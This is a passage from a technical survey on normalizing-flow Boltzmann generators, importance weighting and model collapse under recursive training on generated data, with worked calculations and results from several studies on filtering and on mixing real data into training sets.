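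The search can also miss modes, and for the two-dimensional targets the coverage check relied on the same kind of search. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that uses samples from p when they are available. The effective sample size also equals one divided by the average of p/q under p. In the example with 99% and 1%, half of the samples from p land in the neglected mode, so a handful of samples is enough to reveal that mode.

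### A molecule with 22 atoms

Schölkopf and colleagues tested whether a resampled base distribution improves a Boltzmann generator for alanine dipeptide, a small molecule used as a standard benchmark. The arrangement of its atoms is described by 60 numbers once position and orientation are removed. They trained Real NVP flows by maximum likelihood on a million samples from a molecular simulation. A flow with 19 layers and a Gaussian base has about as many parameters as the 16-layer flow with the resampled base.

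| Base | Layers | Log-likelihood (nats) | Mean KL, single coordinates | KL, two main angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 16 | 180.96 | 0.00176 | 4.8 |
| Mixture | 16 | 181.06 | 0.00823 | 10.8 |
| Gaussian | 19 | 181.09 | 0.00135 | 2.3 |
| Resampled | 16 | 181.18 | 0.00112 | 3.0 |

The resampled base gave the best likelihood and the best fit to single coordinates. The deeper flow with a plain Gaussian base best matched the joint distribution of two angles that largely determine the molecule's shape (last column). Resampling helped more in residual flows, where it raised the log-likelihood by almost one nat.

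The training objective mattered far more than the base. Flows trained by reverse KL, using only the energy, had log-likelihoods on simulation data of −278 with the Gaussian base and −184 with the resampled one. Such low values are consistent with a flow that misses part of p, though the likelihood alone does not show which part.

Schölkopf and colleagues do not report effective sample sizes, so it is unclear whether the resampled base would make a better sampler. Drawing a sample with it took four times as long. If drawing samples took up most of the computing time, the effective sample size for the same number of draws would have to be four times as high to compensate.

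Later in 2022, Midgley and colleagues used FAB to train a flow on the same molecule from its energy alone. The flow approximated p better than one trained by maximum likelihood on simulation samples, and it used a hundredth as many energy evaluations.

### Samplers from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods break the problem into easier steps. Feng and colleagues trained a chain of flows that each move the samples part of the way from a simple distribution to p, and reweighted the samples after every stage. They applied the method to molecules of 12, 14 and 18 atoms. For the 18-atom molecule, leaving the samples unchanged gave a higher effective sample size than applying the trained flow in the last five of the ten stages.

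*Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (Grenioux, OuYang and Wu, 2026) describes a sampler that removes noise in steps, as a diffusion model does. At each step, a flow proposes clean arrangements that fit the current noisy one. Because the flow's density is exact, the sampler can correct these proposals towards p.

*Jeffreys Flow* (2026) trains on the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. The forward term ties the flow to modes in a set of reference samples, and the reverse term uses the energy to correct biases in that set. *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (2026) replaces the flow with an autoregressive model, which needs no invertible map. It also explains that a fast approximation to the density of continuous flows is unsuitable here because its noise would carry over into the importance weights.

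For systems with discrete states, *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (He, Blessing and colleagues, 2026) reports much less mode collapse on standard models of magnetism and a sampler that handles grids of up to 2,500 sites.

### When only data are available

Without a formula for p, nobody can compute the weights exactly. One option is to use samples from q without weighting them. *Coarse-Grained Boltzmann Generators* calls models used this way Boltzmann emulators, and their estimates are only as accurate as q.

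The alternative is to estimate the ratio p/q, for example with a classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated samples. If a perfect classifier gives x a probability c(x) of being real, then p(x)/q(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)). An imperfect classifier's errors become errors in the weights. Suppose q matches two equal modes exactly, but the classifier overestimates the ratio in one of them by a factor of 1.5. Weighting then turns a correct 50/50 split into 60/40.

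Rare errors are also hard to learn. If 1% of the generated samples lie in a gap, a classifier trained on 1,000 generated samples has only about ten examples from the gap.

One advantage of data over a formula is that a mode the model has lost still appears among the real samples. Comparing these with the generated samples can show that the mode is missing, although weighting the generated samples cannot restore it.

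## Retraining on generated data

A model trained on samples from q also learns q's errors. It fits the stray samples in the gaps between modes as if they were real data, and it has no examples from the modes that q has lost. People may train on generated data deliberately, because real data are scarce or private, or accidentally, because the text and images they collect from the web include generated ones.

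### How stray mass adds up

Suppose that every generation trains only on samples from the one before and reproduces their distribution, except that it moves 1% of the remaining valid mass into the gaps. If none of it returns, the share in the gaps after t generations is

1 − 0.99ᵗ,

which is 9.6% after ten generations and half after 69.

Assuming a constant one-way leak can underestimate or overestimate the share of samples in the gap. For kernel density estimation on the clusters at −1 and 1, this share can be calculated exactly, because each generation adds h² on average to the variance of each cluster. With a bandwidth h of 0.1, the first generation raises the share of samples in the gap (within 0.7 of zero) from 0.14% to 1.7%. At that fixed rate, the share would be 15% after ten generations and 79% after a hundred, but the actual shares are 18% and 34%. The leak speeds up at first because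 wider clusters have more mass near the edge of the gap. It later slows down because smoothing also carries mass back out.

Real data limit the build-up. If a share r of every training set is real and the leak is again 1%, the share in the gaps approaches

0.01 / (1 − 0.99(1 − r)),

which is 9.2% for r = 10% and 2.0% for r = 50%. Another option is to keep the original data and add an equally large batch from each generation. The share in the gaps is then 2.9% after ten generations and 7.2% after a thousand, so it still grows, but very slowly.

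### How rare data disappear

Finite samples can cause the opposite error by leaving out rare events. The chance that M samples contain no example of an event with probability π is (1 − π)ᴹ, or about 37% when π is one in M. If the next model copies the frequencies in its training data, a missing event can never come back.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that such a chain always ends with a single outcome. The chance that a given outcome is the last one left equals its original probability, so a mode with 1% of the mass has a 99% chance of eventually vanishing.

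Large modes take a long time to disappear. If each generation is trained on M samples, a standard approximation from population genetics gives an average of about 1.4 × M generations before one of two equal modes vanishes, or 70,000 generations if M is 50,000. A mode that starts with ten samples out of 50,000 lasts about 190 generations on average.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that repeatedly refitting a Gaussian to its own samples drives its variance to zero and its expected squared Wasserstein distance from the original to infinity. In most runs, the mean stops moving once the variance is close to zero. The expected distance keeps growing because of rare runs in which the variance grows before it shrinks.

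Larger samples delay these losses. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) bounds the total variation distance for a simple diffusion model. When models train only on generated data, the number of samples must grow with the fourth power of the number of generations to limit the error.

### Retraining on a grid, shapes and digits

Aithal and colleagues trained each diffusion model only on samples from the previous one to see how mode interpolation builds up. On the grid of 25 Gaussians, with 100,000 samples per generation, the modes had almost merged into one by generation 20. In later papers, models trained on similar grids put 1.2% to 1.6% of their samples between modes. At a fixed rate, only 21% to 28% of samples would fall there by generation 20, so the rate probably rose. One plausible reason is that samples between modes become training points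 and divide each gap into smaller ones, which a smooth score fills more easily.

In the images of shapes, the share of samples with a repeated shape also grew faster than linearly. Aithal and colleagues describe the growth as exponential.

They then tried filtering the samples before each round of training. They generated more samples than they needed and discarded those with the highest trajectory variance, which, as described earlier, is a sign of a stray sample. For comparison, they discarded the same number at random. For MNIST digits, they generated 65,000 images and kept 60,000.

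Filtering by variance beat random filtering in every generation, with fewer stray samples on the grid and the shapes and a lower FID on the digits. Sample quality still declined, but more slowly.

### Does keeping the real data prevent collapse?

Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of decline model collapse. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later model on text generated by the previous one. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. When the later models were trained without any of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When each training set kept 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

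The generated text showed both kinds of error. A growing share had high probability under the first model, but there was also a growing tail of text that the first model would almost never produce. Some of the lost variety probably came from the sampling method, because the experiment used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so avoids the tail even without retraining.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) found similar effects in image models. When models were trained only on generated data, precision and recall both fell. By generation 10, the clusters of the ten MNIST digits had drifted and merged, and the digits were illegible. When the sampler favoured quality over variety, as guidance does, precision rose but recall fell faster. Keeping the original images in every training set only slowed the decline, but adding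 enough new real images in each generation prevented it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most studies replace the old data in each generation, while in practice data accumulate. They trained language models with up to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories generated by larger language models. Test loss rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but not when they were added to the original stories and all earlier output. A diffusion model of molecules gave similar results.

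They also solved the case of linear regression. If data are replaced, the squared error after n generations is n times the first one. If they accumulate, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first one, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

That limit depends on the errors being random and independent. Generation i supplies a share 1/i of the data, so its random error adds 1/i² to the squared error. Errors that always point the same way add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound. Leakage into the gaps always points the same way, so the share in the earlier calculation kept growing even with accumulated data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports a simulation in which biased estimates collapsed faster than unbiased ones with the same error at each step.

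Two of the experiments fit this explanation. The variational autoencoders that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on faces slowly got worse even with accumulated data, and stopped producing details such as glasses. The face generator that Alemohammad and colleagues trained also got worse, although its training set contained all the real images and a growing pool of generated ones.

The two teams also define collapse differently. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that grows without limit, while Alemohammad and colleagues count any growing distance from the data. A model that gets worse and then levels off could therefore count as collapsed under the second definition but not the first.

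### The dispute in 2026

Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study how much real data a model needs when nobody can tell which data are real. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, they consider a Gaussian that is refitted to all data collected so far, with real and generated samples mixed in every new batch. They prove that any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the fit to the true distribution. Even a shrinking share is enough if it falls as slowly as 1/ln t, but not if it falls like 1/√t.

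When a model is retrained on a mix of real and generated data, its error falls at the same rate as with real data alone if less than half of each new batch is generated. If 90% is generated, the dataset must grow 32-fold to halve the mean squared error of the estimated mean, and at 99% it must grow about 10¹⁵-fold. Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, but their FID stopped improving after a while when a large share of the images was generated.

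The theorem concerns a Gaussian fitted to Gaussian data, which has only one mode, so it covers sampling errors but not stray mass between modes. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the error from truncating the diffusion process, which recurs in every generation. This error alone makes the models drift away from the data, even when each generation trains on some fresh real samples. The drift can be small if most of the data are real. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model of a ten-dimensional Gaussian mixture remained stable when 90% of each training set was fresh data.

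*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse. This is compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's result if collapse means that a model performs worse than it would if trained only on real data. In their Gaussian model, however, a small share does not cause permanent decline.

### What a filter removes

A filter can prevent stray samples from building up, but it also removes some good samples from the next model's training data. Suppose a filter catches 95% of bad samples and keeps 96% of good ones, roughly the rates Aithal and colleagues report for their synthetic datasets. If 1% of 10,000 samples are bad, the filter removes 95 bad samples and 396 good ones.

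| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 100 | 9,900 |
| Kept | 5 | 9,504 |
| Rejected | 95 | 396 |

Filtering reduces the share of bad samples from 1% to 0.05%, but 81% of the samples it rejects are good. If those good samples are a random selection of all the good ones, rejecting them wastes only computing time.

If all 396 rejected good samples come from the rarest 10% of the valid mass, that tail's share of the good samples drops to 6.3%. The total variation distance from p rises from 1% to almost 4%, so by this measure the filter does more harm than good. If the next model reproduces this distribution and the filter again rejects 4% of the good samples, all from the same tail, the share drops to 2.3%. A third round removes the tail completely.

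Aithal and colleagues report that filtering the digits reduced diversity only slightly, so their filter probably rejects more than just the tails. But it might become less effective over many generations, because stray samples that get through become training data, and a later model may learn them as a separate mode. Its estimates for such samples would then settle early, and the variance test would no longer flag them.

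### Why the model's own likelihood is not enough

Another possible filter discards the samples with the lowest likelihood under the model. It cannot reliably find regions where the model assigns too much density, because that depends on the ratio of the model density q to the true density p, and the filter uses only q. For example, if the model places a strip of density between two clusters, the strip could match the data (p = q) or be an error (p = 0), and a filter based on q alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

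A likelihood filter removes stray samples when their density is low, but it also removes rare genuine samples. It can even increase the share of false samples. In the earlier example, the model gives all 10,000 false inputs a higher likelihood than any genuine one, so discarding the least likely 5% of samples removes only genuine ones and raises the false share from 1% to 1.05%.

An independent check needs information about p that does not come from the model. A program can count the shapes in an image, a person can count the fingers on a hand, and in physics the energy gives p up to a constant. A classifier trained on real and generated samples can also find regions where the model generates too many samples. A second generative model is weaker evidence because it may make the same errors.

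Finding a missing mode requires checking the model against real data, as the recall metric does, and those data must be varied enough. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that for a Gaussian, repeatedly selecting samples near a fixed target drives the variance to zero, even if all earlier data stay in the training set.

They also tested filters on diffusion models, keeping a quarter of the generated images in each of ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, keeping the images closest to the average of a skewed reference set gave a recall of 0.35, compared with 0.48 for a random choice and 0.58 for a reference set built jointly from several institutions' data. On CelebA, the skewed reference set gave a higher recall than a random choice (0.46 against 0.28), so a narrow reference set does not always reduce variety.

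Counting samples per class can miss a loss within a class. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image models on a mix of fresh Fashion-MNIST images and generated ones, some of which they had perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbations had caused the classifier to label some other items as bags while scattering the generated bags away from the centre of their class, so the two errors partly cancelled in the count.
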